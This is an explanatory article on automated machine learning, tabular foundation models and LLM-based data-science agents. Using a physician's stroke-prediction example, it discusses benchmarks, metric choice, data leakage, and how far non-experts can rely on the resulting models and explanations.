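# Automated machine-learning training and interpretability, and whether non-experts can safely trust the results

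## What is being automated, and who counts as a non-expert

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that prepares data and chooses a model type and settings, decisions that a machine-learning specialist would otherwise make. The user supplies a table of past cases and names the column to predict, and the software returns a model that predicts that column for new cases. *Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) compared four commercial products, from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O, that covered everything from data preparation to evaluation without requiring the user to write code. Other software generates explanations of finished models, also with little expert work. These tools let people who have never studied machine learning build models and act on their predictions. Because these users cannot inspect a model themselves, they need to know under what conditions they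 can rely on it and on the explanation that comes with it.

### Learning from a table of patients

Suppose a physician who cannot program has a table of 5,000 past patients, one per row, and wants to predict which of her present patients will have a stroke. The columns for age, blood pressure, smoking and irregular heartbeat are *features*, the inputs to the prediction. Another column is the *label*, the outcome to predict, which here is whether the patient had a stroke in the five years after the visit. *Supervised learning* means fitting a function from features to labels using cases whose labels are known. The fitted function, called the *model*, takes a new patient's features and returns a number, such as a 12% risk of stroke.

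Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone has to choose before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions like "older than 70?", and its depth is the maximum number of questions in a row. A tree that is deep enough can single out every patient in the table and reproduce all 5,000 outcomes perfectly, but it may then do badly on new patients.

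To guard against this a specialist splits the table, for instance into 3,000 training patients, 1,000 validation patients and 1,000 test patients. Let $x_i$ be the features of patient $i$ and $y_i$ the label, let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $\lambda$ for the hyperparameters, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the truth. For one fixed $\lambda$, training finds

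$$\hat\theta(\lambda)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{3000}\sum_{i\in\text{training}}\ell\big(f_{\theta,\lambda}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The specialist repeats this for many settings and keeps the one that does best on the validation patients, whom the model did not see in training:

$$\hat\lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i\in\text{validation}}\ell\big(f_{\hat\theta(\lambda),\lambda}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

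The core of AutoML is an automatic search for $\hat\lambda$, with $\lambda$ extended to include the type of model and the preparation of the data. The search therefore covers whole *pipelines*, meaning every step from raw data to prediction.

The winner's validation score overstates how well it will do on new patients. Among several hundred candidates, some will do well on the 1,000 validation patients by luck, and the search favours these as well as the good ones. The difference between the score on the data used for choosing and the score on new data is the *generalisation gap*. The specialist therefore keeps the 1,000 test patients aside until the end and uses them once to judge the chosen model. Even that score is meaningful only if the pipeline is free of data leakage, meaning information that the model will not have in use.

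### The steps, and who does them

Fitting and tuning models is a small part of a specialist's job. The table below follows the stages in *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) and adds deployment and monitoring. The last column roughly describes current practice.

| Step | In the stroke example | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Which kind of stroke, within how many years, in which patients? | Mostly people |
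| Cleaning the data | Merging records; deciding what an empty blood-pressure field means | Software does the operations, people supply the meaning |
| Building labels and data sets | Marking who had a stroke after the visit; splitting the table | Software splits, people usually set the labelling rule |
| Constructing features | Turning a list of readings into an average for the past year | Largely software |
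| Choosing, training and tuning | Tree, regression or neural network, and how large | Software |
| Evaluating | Scoring the test patients; weighing a missed stroke against a false alarm | Software computes scores, people decide which score matters |
| Explaining and reporting | Which features drove an estimate; what to tell colleagues | Software drafts, people draw the conclusion |
| Deploying | Connecting the model to the clinic's records | Engineers, or a commercial platform |
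| Monitoring | Watching for changes in the patients or the equipment | Mostly people |

Karmaker and colleagues graded tools by how many of these steps they automate. At level 3 the software chooses and tunes a model, at level 4 it also constructs features, and at level 5 it also builds the labels and data sets. At level 6 it does the rest, including framing the question and reporting the answer. Their example of level 6 is a hospital where doctors hand over brain recordings and say in their own terms that they want to know which patients are at risk of epilepsy. In 2020 they could not name a system at that level.

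Framing is hard to automate because a goal such as "predict stroke" is not yet a prediction task. According to Karmaker and colleagues, a task needs an outcome that a computer can calculate, a window of time over which to calculate it, and a lead, which is how far ahead the prediction must come. The patient data does not determine which lead to choose, and a stroke model with a lead of one day could be very accurate but of little use for prevention.

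Since then developers have turned to *agents*, language models that work in a loop, writing and running code and acting on the results. An agent accepts a request in plain English, which removes one obstacle for the physician, but it helps much less with the start and end of the process. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 such systems and found that most concentrate on exploring data and building models, and neglect understanding the problem, deployment and monitoring. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) found a similar imbalance in research papers, counting 41 on data analysis and 33 on model building and evaluation, but 3 on problem definition and 1 on deployment. In one benchmark that the survey describes, an agent built on GPT-4o recovered about 60% of the predefined insights when its goal was well specified, and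 about 40% when the goal was vague. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the drop is still relevant because newcomers tend to bring vague goals.

More recent tests show better results for the middle of the process, but not good enough to leave it unsupervised. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 275 data-science tasks on a working computer and checked each answer with a script. The best model, Claude-4.6-Sonnet, completed 56.7%. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day competition in which 29 teams could use any AI tools. Three coding tools, entered afterwards and working alone, placed 9th, 10th and 11th. The contest favoured people, because its designers built the synthetic data so that generic methods would do poorly, and each tool had only ten minutes per challenge.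 Newer models have also come out since both tests. According to Luo and colleagues, the best teams stood out for their knowledge of the field, their understanding of why a model was failing, and their judgement about which model would hold up on new data. A physician has the field knowledge but probably not the other two skills.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining the machinery

The word "explanation" covers two quite different products.

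One kind of explanation covers why a model made a particular prediction. For a patient with an estimated risk of 12%, software might report that an irregular heartbeat raised the estimate and a normal blood pressure lowered it. This is a *local* explanation because it concerns one patient. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that age counts for more than smoking across all patients. Both describe how inputs relate to outputs, and software can produce them for almost any model without examining its internal workings. Their *faithfulness*, meaning whether they match what the model actually computes, is a separate question.

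The other product describes what the internal parts of a neural network do. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Researchers try to find out what a unit, or a pattern across many units, responds to. *Automated interpretability* uses AI models to do this and write the descriptions. It is needed for large networks, because nobody can read their parameters directly. The physician hardly needs it if her model is a shallow decision tree, because she can read the questions in the tree. If her model is a neural network, a description of a unit would not tell her why Mrs Jones got 12% unless someone also traced how that unit affected the result.

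AutoML also requires an explanation of why the software chose one pipeline over another. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish the interpretability of the AutoML system from that of the final model, and expect domain experts to care mostly about the model. In a small pilot study by Drozdal and colleagues, the four participants, all graduate students in computer science, cared about the process as well. One complained, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

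### The non-experts

A non-expert is a person without training in machine learning, who may still be an expert in something else. The physician, for example, knows far more about stroke than most people who could build her a model. Karmaker and colleagues define the *domain expert* in the same way, as someone fluent in the field of application with minimal knowledge of how machine learning works. Their data scientist is fluent in machine learning but has minimal knowledge of the field of application. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses "data expert" to cover both, but *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) uses it to mean the domain expert.

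People who lack the same training still have to judge different things. The physician has to judge whether the label captures the event she cares about and whether an estimate makes sense for her patient. She may also be the only one who knows that nurses leave the blood-pressure field empty when a patient looks healthy.

A business analyst at the same hospital works with spreadsheets and might use the stroke estimates to plan beds. The analyst needs to know whether the columns still mean what they did when the model was built. A model that scores well on individual patients also may not forecast well for a whole ward.

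The manager who approves deployment may never look at the model's predictions. *Towards Human-centered Design* gives business owners and administrators the task of assessing what an application can do and whether it complies with regulation. For the clinic, that means judging whether the model improves on current practice enough to justify its mistakes, and who answers for them. Managers also use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers and clients, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out. This gives them a reason to favor reassuring explanations.

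Auditors check for legal compliance, fairness, safety and privacy, so they need formal records of where the data came from, what the software tried and how it tested the result. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that this formality can conflict with the simplicity that end-users want, so one explanation will rarely serve both groups.

The patient is also a non-expert, and chose neither the software nor the data. People affected by a decision need to be able to contest it or seek a remedy, so the patient must be able to tell whether the facts about them are right and whom to approach if they are not. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by decisions want to know, finds that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

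### Trust, reliance and safety

*Trust* is an attitude and *reliance* is a behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, take this distinction from John Lee and Katrina See, who define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but they can observe reliance directly, for example by checking whether a physician changes her estimate after reading the model's.

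Confusing trust as an attitude with trusting behavior has made the evidence harder to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that both claimed to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and found that explanations increased trust, while the other used a survey scale and found no effect. These results need not conflict, because the first experiment measured behavior and the second measured attitude. Drozdal and colleagues measured willingness to deploy a model, which is somewhere between the two.

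A person can also rely more on a source they trust less. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students regarded teaching staff as more credible than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because asking a person had social drawbacks. A busy physician could likewise doubt a risk score and follow it anyway, and a questionnaire about trust would not show that she relied on it.

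More reliance is not better in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which requires some ability to tell them apart. Suppose the model classifies 90 of 100 patients correctly and the physician accepts every result. She is right 90 times, perhaps more often than she would have been alone, but she has over-relied in all ten cases where the model was wrong. Her high score comes from the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether she would notice a less accurate model's errors.

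People rely on a model safely when someone notices its errors before they do harm and can act on them. No single person has to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones perfectly. Lindauer and colleagues give examples of people in this role, such as a specialist who suspects data leakage because a model performs too well, or a physician who has the final say over a treatment that a model suggests. The software seldom fills the role itself. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 45 agents and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

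The people who notice a model's faults are often not the people who can act on them. A physician may see that a model underestimates stroke risk in younger patients, but the hospital's IT department controls whether it runs. The manager could withdraw the model but sees no patients. An auditor who finds the fault in the annual review can prevent only later harm, and a patient may not learn of the fault until they have a stroke.

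## How software searches for and builds a model

Software needs the least help in the middle of the process, where it chooses, trains and tunes a model. A search-based AutoML tool does this by trying combinations of algorithms and settings from a menu preset by its developers. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the score and rewrites the program, so it isn't limited to a fixed menu. For tables, software can now skip most of the search by using large models, trained by several companies and research groups, that can make predictions for a table they have never seen.

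### One search over algorithms and settings

A search for the best $\hat\lambda$ within one type of model leaves open which type to use. In 2013 Chris Thornton, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown treated the two choices as a single problem, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation (CASH), and built a tool called Auto-WEKA to solve it. Let $\mathcal A=\{A^{(1)},\dots,A^{(R)}\}$ be the algorithms on the menu and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ the settings that algorithm $A^{(j)}$ accepts. The tool divides the data into a training part and a validation part in $K$ different ways and looks for

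$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}}\in\arg\min_{A^{(j)}\in\mathcal A,\ \lambda\in\Lambda^{(j)}}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the $i$-th validation part after algorithm $A^{(j)}$, with settings $\lambda$, has trained on the $i$-th training part. Setting $K=1$ gives the single split into training and validation patients. With $K=5$, the physician's tool would set aside her 1,000 test patients, divide the other 4,000 into five groups of 800, train on four groups and score on the fifth, and repeat until it had scored on each group once. The average depends less on which patients happened to land in one group, but every candidate must be trained five times.

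The search is difficult for two reasons. The settings are nested, so which ones apply depends on the algorithm (logistic regression, for example, has no tree depth). And nobody has a formula for the loss as a function of the settings, so the software has to train each candidate to measure how good it is. The time needed to try every candidate grows quickly. Three algorithms with four settings each, and five values per setting, make $3\times5^4=1{,}875$ candidates. With five groups, that means 9,375 trainings, which take six and a half days at a minute each. Real tools have far more candidates because they also search over ways to prepare the data.

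### Choosing the next candidate

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of training runs by using the scores so far to decide what to try next. The tool fits a model of the scores, uses it to pick the most promising candidate, trains that candidate, adds the result to the record, and repeats. The score model is separate from the model that will predict strokes. It takes settings as input and, for any untried setting, gives a predicted loss and a measure of that prediction's uncertainty.

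Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool has tried three kinds of model. Logistic regression had a validation loss of 0.26, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a loss of 0.25. Boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the ones before, had losses of 0.30 at depth 2, 0.24 at depth 6 and 0.28 at depth 10. The best loss so far is 0.24. To keep the example to one dimension, consider only which depth of boosted trees to try next.

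A common score model is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar losses. Let it start from the assumption that losses scatter around 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that the correlation between two depths shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for each step between them. For depth 7, these assumptions put a weight of 0.74 on the result at depth 6 and 0.24 on the result at depth 10, so the predicted loss is

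$$\mu(7)=0.27+0.74\,(0.24-0.27)+0.24\,(0.28-0.27)\approx0.250$$

with an uncertainty $\sigma(7)$ of about 0.012. The tool then needs a rule that combines the two numbers. A popular one is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best loss so far, counting zero when it fails to:

$$\text{EI}(\lambda)=(L_{\text{best}}-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{L_{\text{best}}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

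where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

| Depth | Predicted loss | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.255 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| 7 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0.0013 |
| 8 | 0.260 | 0.014 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.278 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |

The tool picks depth 7, which has about a 19% chance of beating the 0.24 loss already achieved, the highest chance of the four depths. Its predicted loss is worse than 0.24, but the prediction is uncertain enough that the actual loss could be lower. Depth 12 has the most uncertain prediction, but its predicted loss is too poor to justify training a model at that depth.

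Suppose depth 7 scores 0.235, the new best. This result also lowers the prediction for depth 8 from 0.260 to 0.250, so the tool tries depth 8 next. If that scores 0.243, no remaining depth has an expected improvement above about 0.0002, and the tool would do better to vary another setting or go back to the random forest. It has trained five of the twelve possible depths. The saving is modest with one setting but grows as more are added. Many real tools use a random forest as the score model, partly because it copes better with settings that exist only for some algorithms.

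Choosing candidates more cleverly does not remove the generalisation gap: the step from 0.240 to 0.235 may be partly luck with these validation patients.

### Warm starts and ensembles

Auto-sklearn, which Matthias Feurer and colleagues published in 2015, built on Auto-WEKA by adding one step at the start of the search and another at the end (Stocker, 2026, *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*). The first step is a *warm start*, in which the tool begins with settings that did well on similar tables in the past instead of arbitrary candidates. It measures similarity with numerical summaries of each table, called meta-features, such as the number of rows or how rare the positive cases are. If the physician's table resembled three old medical tables on which boosted trees of depth 6 had performed best, the search would begin with that setting.

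This kind of memory holds only numbers. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) points out that such memory cannot store a qualitative lesson, such as that a certain way of cutting up text fails on a certain dataset and why it fails.

At the other end auto-sklearn added automatic *ensembling*. A search leaves behind dozens of trained candidates, and throwing away all but the winner wastes them. An ensemble combines several. If three models put a patient's stroke risk at 8%, 12% and 19%, their plain average is 13%. Averaging helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. For $M$ models whose errors average out to zero, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two, the variance of the averaged error is

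$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Four models with $\rho=0.5$ reduce it to 62.5% of the original, and four copies of the same model ($\rho=1$) bring no gain. The formula assumes equally good members, and a weak one can make the result worse. Kim and colleagues' agent recorded this lesson in a contest to tell dogs from cats and reused it in two later image contests. Their system averages its three best models and keeps the ensemble only if it beats the best single member on the validation data.

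The physician could read a single tree of depth 4 from top to bottom, but not an ensemble that takes a weighted vote of thirty boosted models. She has to depend on software to explain the ensemble, and no score reflects this drawback.

Other early tools changed the search method but still chose from a preset menu. TPOT evolves pipelines by mutating and recombining them. Amazon's AutoGluon puts less effort into tuning and more into ensembling. It trains a list of strong models with sensible settings and then *stacks* them, meaning that a second layer of models receives the first layer's predictions as extra inputs. According to Stocker, Auto-WEKA, auto-sklearn and TPOT excel inside a search space that people have specified, but cannot reason about a new formulation of the problem. If the useful feature in the stroke data is the change between a patient's last two blood-pressure readings, these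 tools will not find it unless someone has put that operation on the menu.

### Models that arrive already trained

With a newer kind of model, the *tabular foundation model*, developers do nearly all of the work before the physician gets involved. They train a neural network once, on a huge number of tables, to predict missing labels in tables it was not trained on. The best-known family is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs.

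The training tables are mostly synthetic. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how they generate one. The generator draws a random network of cause and effect, in which each variable is a random function of its parents. It passes random numbers through the network, names some of the variables as features and one as the target, and hides the rest. If the features turn out to carry no usable signal about the target, it discards the table and draws again. The neural network then sees most rows of the table with their labels and has to predict the labels of the others. If $D$ stands for the labelled rows, $(x,y)$ for a row whose label is hidden, and $p$ for the generator, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

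$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(D,x,y)\sim p}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

The best possible $q_\theta$ is a Bayesian prediction. It averages over all the cause-and-effect networks the generator could have drawn and gives more weight to those that fit $D$ well. Cheng and colleagues follow a training protocol whose first stage has 500,000 steps with 64 tables each, or 32 million tables in total.

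To use the finished network, the physician supplies her labelled patients and the new patient together, and the network outputs a risk without changing any of its parameters. Her patients serve as $D$, much as a few worked examples in a prompt show a language model what to do. She chooses no algorithm and tunes no settings, so the CASH problem is largely gone for her. The developers made equivalent choices when they designed the generator, though, and those choices matter a great deal. When Cheng and colleagues changed only their generator, their model gained 228 rating points at predicting numerical targets, which is more than the gap between many of the models in the ranking. A physician has no practical way to check whether the synthetic tables resembled hers.

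Early versions of TabPFN could not handle enough data for most uses. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 features, so a table of 5,000 patients would have been too large. The second handled up to 10,000 rows, and the September 2026 version handles up to a million rows and 6,000 features.

To compare such models with older tools, researchers mostly use TabArena, a public benchmark whose ranking grows as new methods appear. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes its contents as 51 datasets of between 748 and 150,000 rows from ten domains, healthcare among them. TabArena rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. If methods $a$ and $b$ have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, then on a dataset from the benchmark

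$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

Cheng and colleagues published a table of 99 entries at the end of October 2026, with the rating of a random forest with default settings fixed at 1,000. Kumo-Tabular leads with 1,957, LimiX-2 is second with 1,948, and TabPFN-3.5 is fourth with 1,859. All three are pretrained models with default settings. Each rating is uncertain by roughly 100 points in either direction, so the order at the top could easily change. Tuned ensembles of boosted trees, for many years the standard choice for tabular data, score around 1,400. Cheng and colleagues rank their own model eleventh, which makes it hard to suspect them of skewing the ranking in their favor.

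AutoGluon is missing from that table, but Jäger and colleagues include version 1.6 in theirs. In these figures, which are the developer's own, TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1,866 and AutoGluon has 1,737 or 1,786 depending on the edition, each with a four-hour limit. A lead of 130 points means winning on about 68% of datasets, and a lead of 80 points about 61%, so AutoGluon still does better on a good share of datasets.

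A rating shows how often a method wins but not by how much. TabArena measures the margin with *improvability*, the percentage by which a method's error would fall, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. In the same results, LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, has an improvability of 20.6% with default settings. Tuning and ensembling lower this to 16.4% but raise the training time per thousand rows from two seconds to about seven minutes. AutoGluon reaches 8.8%, and TabPFN-3.5 reaches 7.0%, also in about two seconds. Pretrained models usually need a graphics processor, so costs cannot be compared by time alone. Still, a pretrained model now gives more accuracy on these tables without any search by the user than the search that defined AutoML for a decade.

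The lead is smaller on data that look more like a clinic's. TabArena mostly draws its test rows from the same population as the training rows. BeyondArena, a harder benchmark of 142 datasets, also includes tables where the test rows come later in time or from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. Ratings in the tables by Cheng and colleagues imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat a tuned ensemble of CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, 96% of the time on TabArena but only about 80% of the time on BeyondArena's classification tables. Jäger and colleagues report that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still do best on the grouped, later-in-time and very large datasets, but that TabPFN-3.5 matches them when tables with more than 100,000 rows are excluded. That should reassure a physician with 5,000 patients, although on some of the grouped datasets Jäger's team let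 their models see which group each row belonged to, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

She may also have to decide where her patients' records go. A pretrained model needs the labelled rows, or a processed copy of them, whenever it makes a prediction. Anyone can download the standard TabPFN-3.5, but Prior Labs offers its most accurate variant through an online service. Using that variant would mean sending patient data to the company.

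### Agents that write the pipeline

An agent writes its own code instead of choosing from a menu. Told to predict the label in the stroke table with the lowest possible loss, it might first print a few rows and count the empty fields. It then writes a script that fills the gaps, trains boosted trees on 80% of the rows and prints the loss on the rest. The script crashes because the smoking column contains words. The agent feeds the error message back to its language model, which rewrites the faulty line, and the second run prints a loss of 0.26. The agent then tries to lower the loss, perhaps by adding the change in blood pressure, which no menu contained.

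Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, put the task into a compact form. A task is a description, a set of data and a metric, a solution is a complete pipeline, and the aim is the solution with the highest score on the metric. The agent sees the description and the public data, and makes its own validation set. Someone else scores the final submission on labels that the agent never had. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a report on an agent from Huawei, uses separate symbols for the two scores. The agent keeps an archive $\mathcal S$ of everything it has built and finally chooses

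$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal S}V(s)\quad\text{with total cost at most }B$$

where $V$ is the validation score it can see and $B$ is its budget of time and computing. The true measure of success is $U(\hat s)$, the score on the hidden labels. This is the CASH problem again with a vastly larger set of candidates, and choosing on $V$ opens the same generalisation gap.

With so many possible programs, an agent needs some discipline about which one to work on. AIDE, the agent that set the pattern for many later ones, keeps its programs in a tree. Each node is a complete script with its score, and each branch is an attempt to change the script above it. AIDE has three operations: it can draft a new script from scratch, debug one that crashed, or improve one that works. In the stroke example it might draft three scripts:

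- Logistic regression, with a loss of 0.262.
- Boosted trees, with a loss of 0.247.
- A neural network, which crashes. After debugging it scores 0.258.

The boosted trees have the best score so far, so AIDE tries to improve them. Adding the change in blood pressure gives a score of 0.241. Also adding averages over the past year gives 0.244, which is worse, so AIDE returns to the 0.241 script and tries a different change. Kim and colleagues call this a greedy search because it keeps building on the best-scoring script so far.

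Greed has a familiar drawback. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, argue that agents of this kind can go on making sensible small changes to a program whose basic approach is wrong, because a score only leads them to accept or reject a change. It does not tell them why the task is hard. Later agents have tried various remedies. MLE-STAR searches the web for suitable models before it writes anything, then removes parts of its program one at a time to find out which ones matter, and it also checks for data leakage. Pro² Agent, which Chen and colleagues built at Google and Johns Hopkins University, keeps a written list of what seems to be limiting performance, with possible remedies and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each remedy. It decides which remedy to test next with the priority

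$$\frac{b}{N+1}$$

where $b$ is the confidence in the remedy and $N$ is the number of earlier attempts on the same problem. A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 for a problem that the agent has already attacked three times gets $0.8/4=0.2$, and so has to wait behind a remedy with a confidence of 0.5 for a problem that it has not touched. Each test changes one thing only. If the gain reaches a target set beforehand, the agent keeps the change and raises its confidence, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version and lowers it. A second language model reviews the code, and the validation labels sit on a separate server, out of reach of the program under test.

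Chen and colleagues tested the idea by comparing agents with the same language models and tools on 22 tasks, three times each. A plain coding loop earned a medal (on the Kaggle contest scale explained below) with its first complete solution on 12.1% of tasks. An agent that first looked up methods on the web did so on 28.8%, and Pro² Agent on 57.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from working out what kind of problem it was, before any score had guided the search.

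Agents also have a form of warm start. Kim and colleagues had their agent write down short lessons after each competition and reread the relevant ones before the next. They report that the share of tasks with a medal rose from 40.9% without lessons to 77.3% with them. Part of that rise may be due to luck on the second attempt, because they reran only the 13 tasks that had failed and kept the medals from the other nine. Their comparison on eight competitions, using the same stock of lessons, is a better test. The agent won a medal in all eight when it loaded only the lessons that applied, and in five both when it loaded every lesson and when it loaded none. The sample is small, but it suggests that selecting the lessons mattered more than having them.

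### MLE-bench

Most of these results come from MLE-bench, which Jun Shern Chan and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisations post a dataset and a metric and people compete to build the best model. The tasks cover images, text, sound and time series as well as tables, so an MLE-bench score does not specifically measure performance on problems like the physician's. The agent receives the task description and the data, works without human help until its time runs out, and submits predictions. A grader scores them and checks where that score would have ranked among the human competitors. Kaggle gives medals by rank, and in a contest with more than a thousand teams a bronze medal means finishing in the top tenth. The headline figure is the percentage of tasks on which the agent earns any medal.

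At launch, the best combination was AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, which earned a medal on 16.9% of the tasks when given 24 hours for each. The table shows how much that figure has changed on the full set of 75 tasks, based on the launch result and a comparison compiled by Chen and colleagues. Results are comparable, if at all, only between runs with the same time limit.

| Time per task | Agent | Language model | Tasks with a medal |
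|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3% |
| 12 hours | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% |
| 12 hours | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% |
| 24 hours | AIDE (2024 launch) | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| 24 hours | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% |
| 24 hours | MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.0% |
| 24 hours | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% |
| 24 hours | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.7% |
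| 24 hours | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 76.0% |

The 24-hour medal rate has roughly quadrupled in two years. Small differences between agents tell us little, because one task is worth 1.3 percentage points and the top three agents in the 24-hour group are within one task of each other. Their hardware also differs, from one graphics processor to two. With an extra day, Pro² Agent won 57 medals (76.0%), four more than it won in 24 hours. The extra time probably helped, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is weak evidence of how much.

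Longer runs may also bring diminishing returns. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tracked four agents, all using the language model GLM 5.2, on 30 MLE-bench tasks. Scores rose quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after about five to ten hours. Later gains came mostly as occasional jumps when an agent happened to find a better solution. One such jump can be enough to win a medal, so this is consistent with Pro² Agent winning a few more medals on its second day.

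Chen and colleagues call 76.0% the highest medal rate reported on the complete benchmark. That may well be right, but their comparison leaves out *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), which describes another evaluation on all 75 tasks, with three repeats of each configuration. Stocker notes that OpenAI has paused new entries to the public leaderboard while it works on making results more comparable, so the latest scores are the developers' own, and for now there is no up-to-date official ranking to check them against.

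Many papers report results only on MLE-Bench Lite, the 22 least complex tasks, and these scores are not directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark. The 77.3% that Kim and colleagues reached in 12 hours is a Lite score, so it does not show an improvement on Pro² Agent's 76.0%. Lite is still useful for measuring how much results depend on the language model. Du and colleagues ran several models in the same agent software for 12 hours per task. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small model, won medals on 37.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 77.3%. They then trained the small model further on other Kaggle competitions, which raised its score to 72.7% and closed most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol.

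How much of this carries over to new problems is uncertain. The competitions are over, and people have published and discussed many winning solutions, which a language model may have seen in training or may find on the web. A medal also shows only that the predictions would have ranked well against other entrants, and in a hard contest the winning model may still be too inaccurate to use.

### The target, the metric and the data

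CASH and agents search in almost entirely different ways, but both start after someone has fixed the target, the metric and the data. These are the labels in $D$, the loss $\mathcal L$ and the rows of $D$ in the CASH formula, and the description, the metric and the data in the definition by Du and colleagues. A pretrained model also needs the labelled rows, and someone still has to decide how to judge its predictions. In a Kaggle competition, the organiser provides all of this, having spent time choosing a question that the data could answer.

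This takes human effort even with ready-made competitions. To build a large stock of practice tasks, Du and colleagues had a chain of agents convert old Kaggle contests, write the scoring programs and repair whatever failed. People still had to review the tasks and remove those with unresolved problems in the labels or the scoring.

*AgentX* (2026) describes agents that improve the recommendations in Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. It contrasts this work with benchmarks, where the goal is fixed before the agent starts. At Kuaishou the goal shifts with the company's priorities, and changes are judged by how users respond in live experiments. In three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for release, with human review along the way. Kuaishou could test its ideas on users, but the physician cannot run live experiments on stroke patients to find out whether she chose the wrong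 metric.

She has to choose one or accept the tool's default. For yes-or-no questions, the default is often accuracy, the share of correct answers. Suppose 50 of her 1,000 test patients went on to have a stroke, and the search produced two models. Model A predicts that nobody will have a stroke. Model B catches 35 of the 50 strokes but raises 100 false alarms.

| | Missed strokes | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a missed stroke counts as 20 false alarms |
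|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 1,000 |
| Model B | 15 | 100 | 88.5% | 400 |

A search for the highest accuracy returns model A, which scores 95% but is useless. A search that minimises weighted errors returns model B. Both searches work as designed. The result depends on the factor of 20, which is a medical judgement about how much worse a missed stroke is for a patient than an unnecessary examination. A better search algorithm, a larger language model or another 24 hours of searching would not supply that judgement.

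The same problem is harder to see in the data. The physician's label column records only strokes that her own hospital treated. A patient who had a stroke while travelling and was treated elsewhere appears in the table as someone who stayed healthy, and so may a patient who moved away the year after the visit. Auto-sklearn, TabPFN and Pro² Agent would all treat these rows as correct, train on them, and then measure their performance on other rows with the same fault. The physician might know which patients the hospital lost track of, but she would have to think of this herself before uploading the table.

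## What people without machine-learning training can build

There is fairly strong evidence that non-experts can use AutoML to build a working model. The model's quality depends heavily on the data, and most studies test it only on data from the same source as the training data. There is much less reason to think that non-experts can judge that quality themselves.

### Who uses AutoML at work

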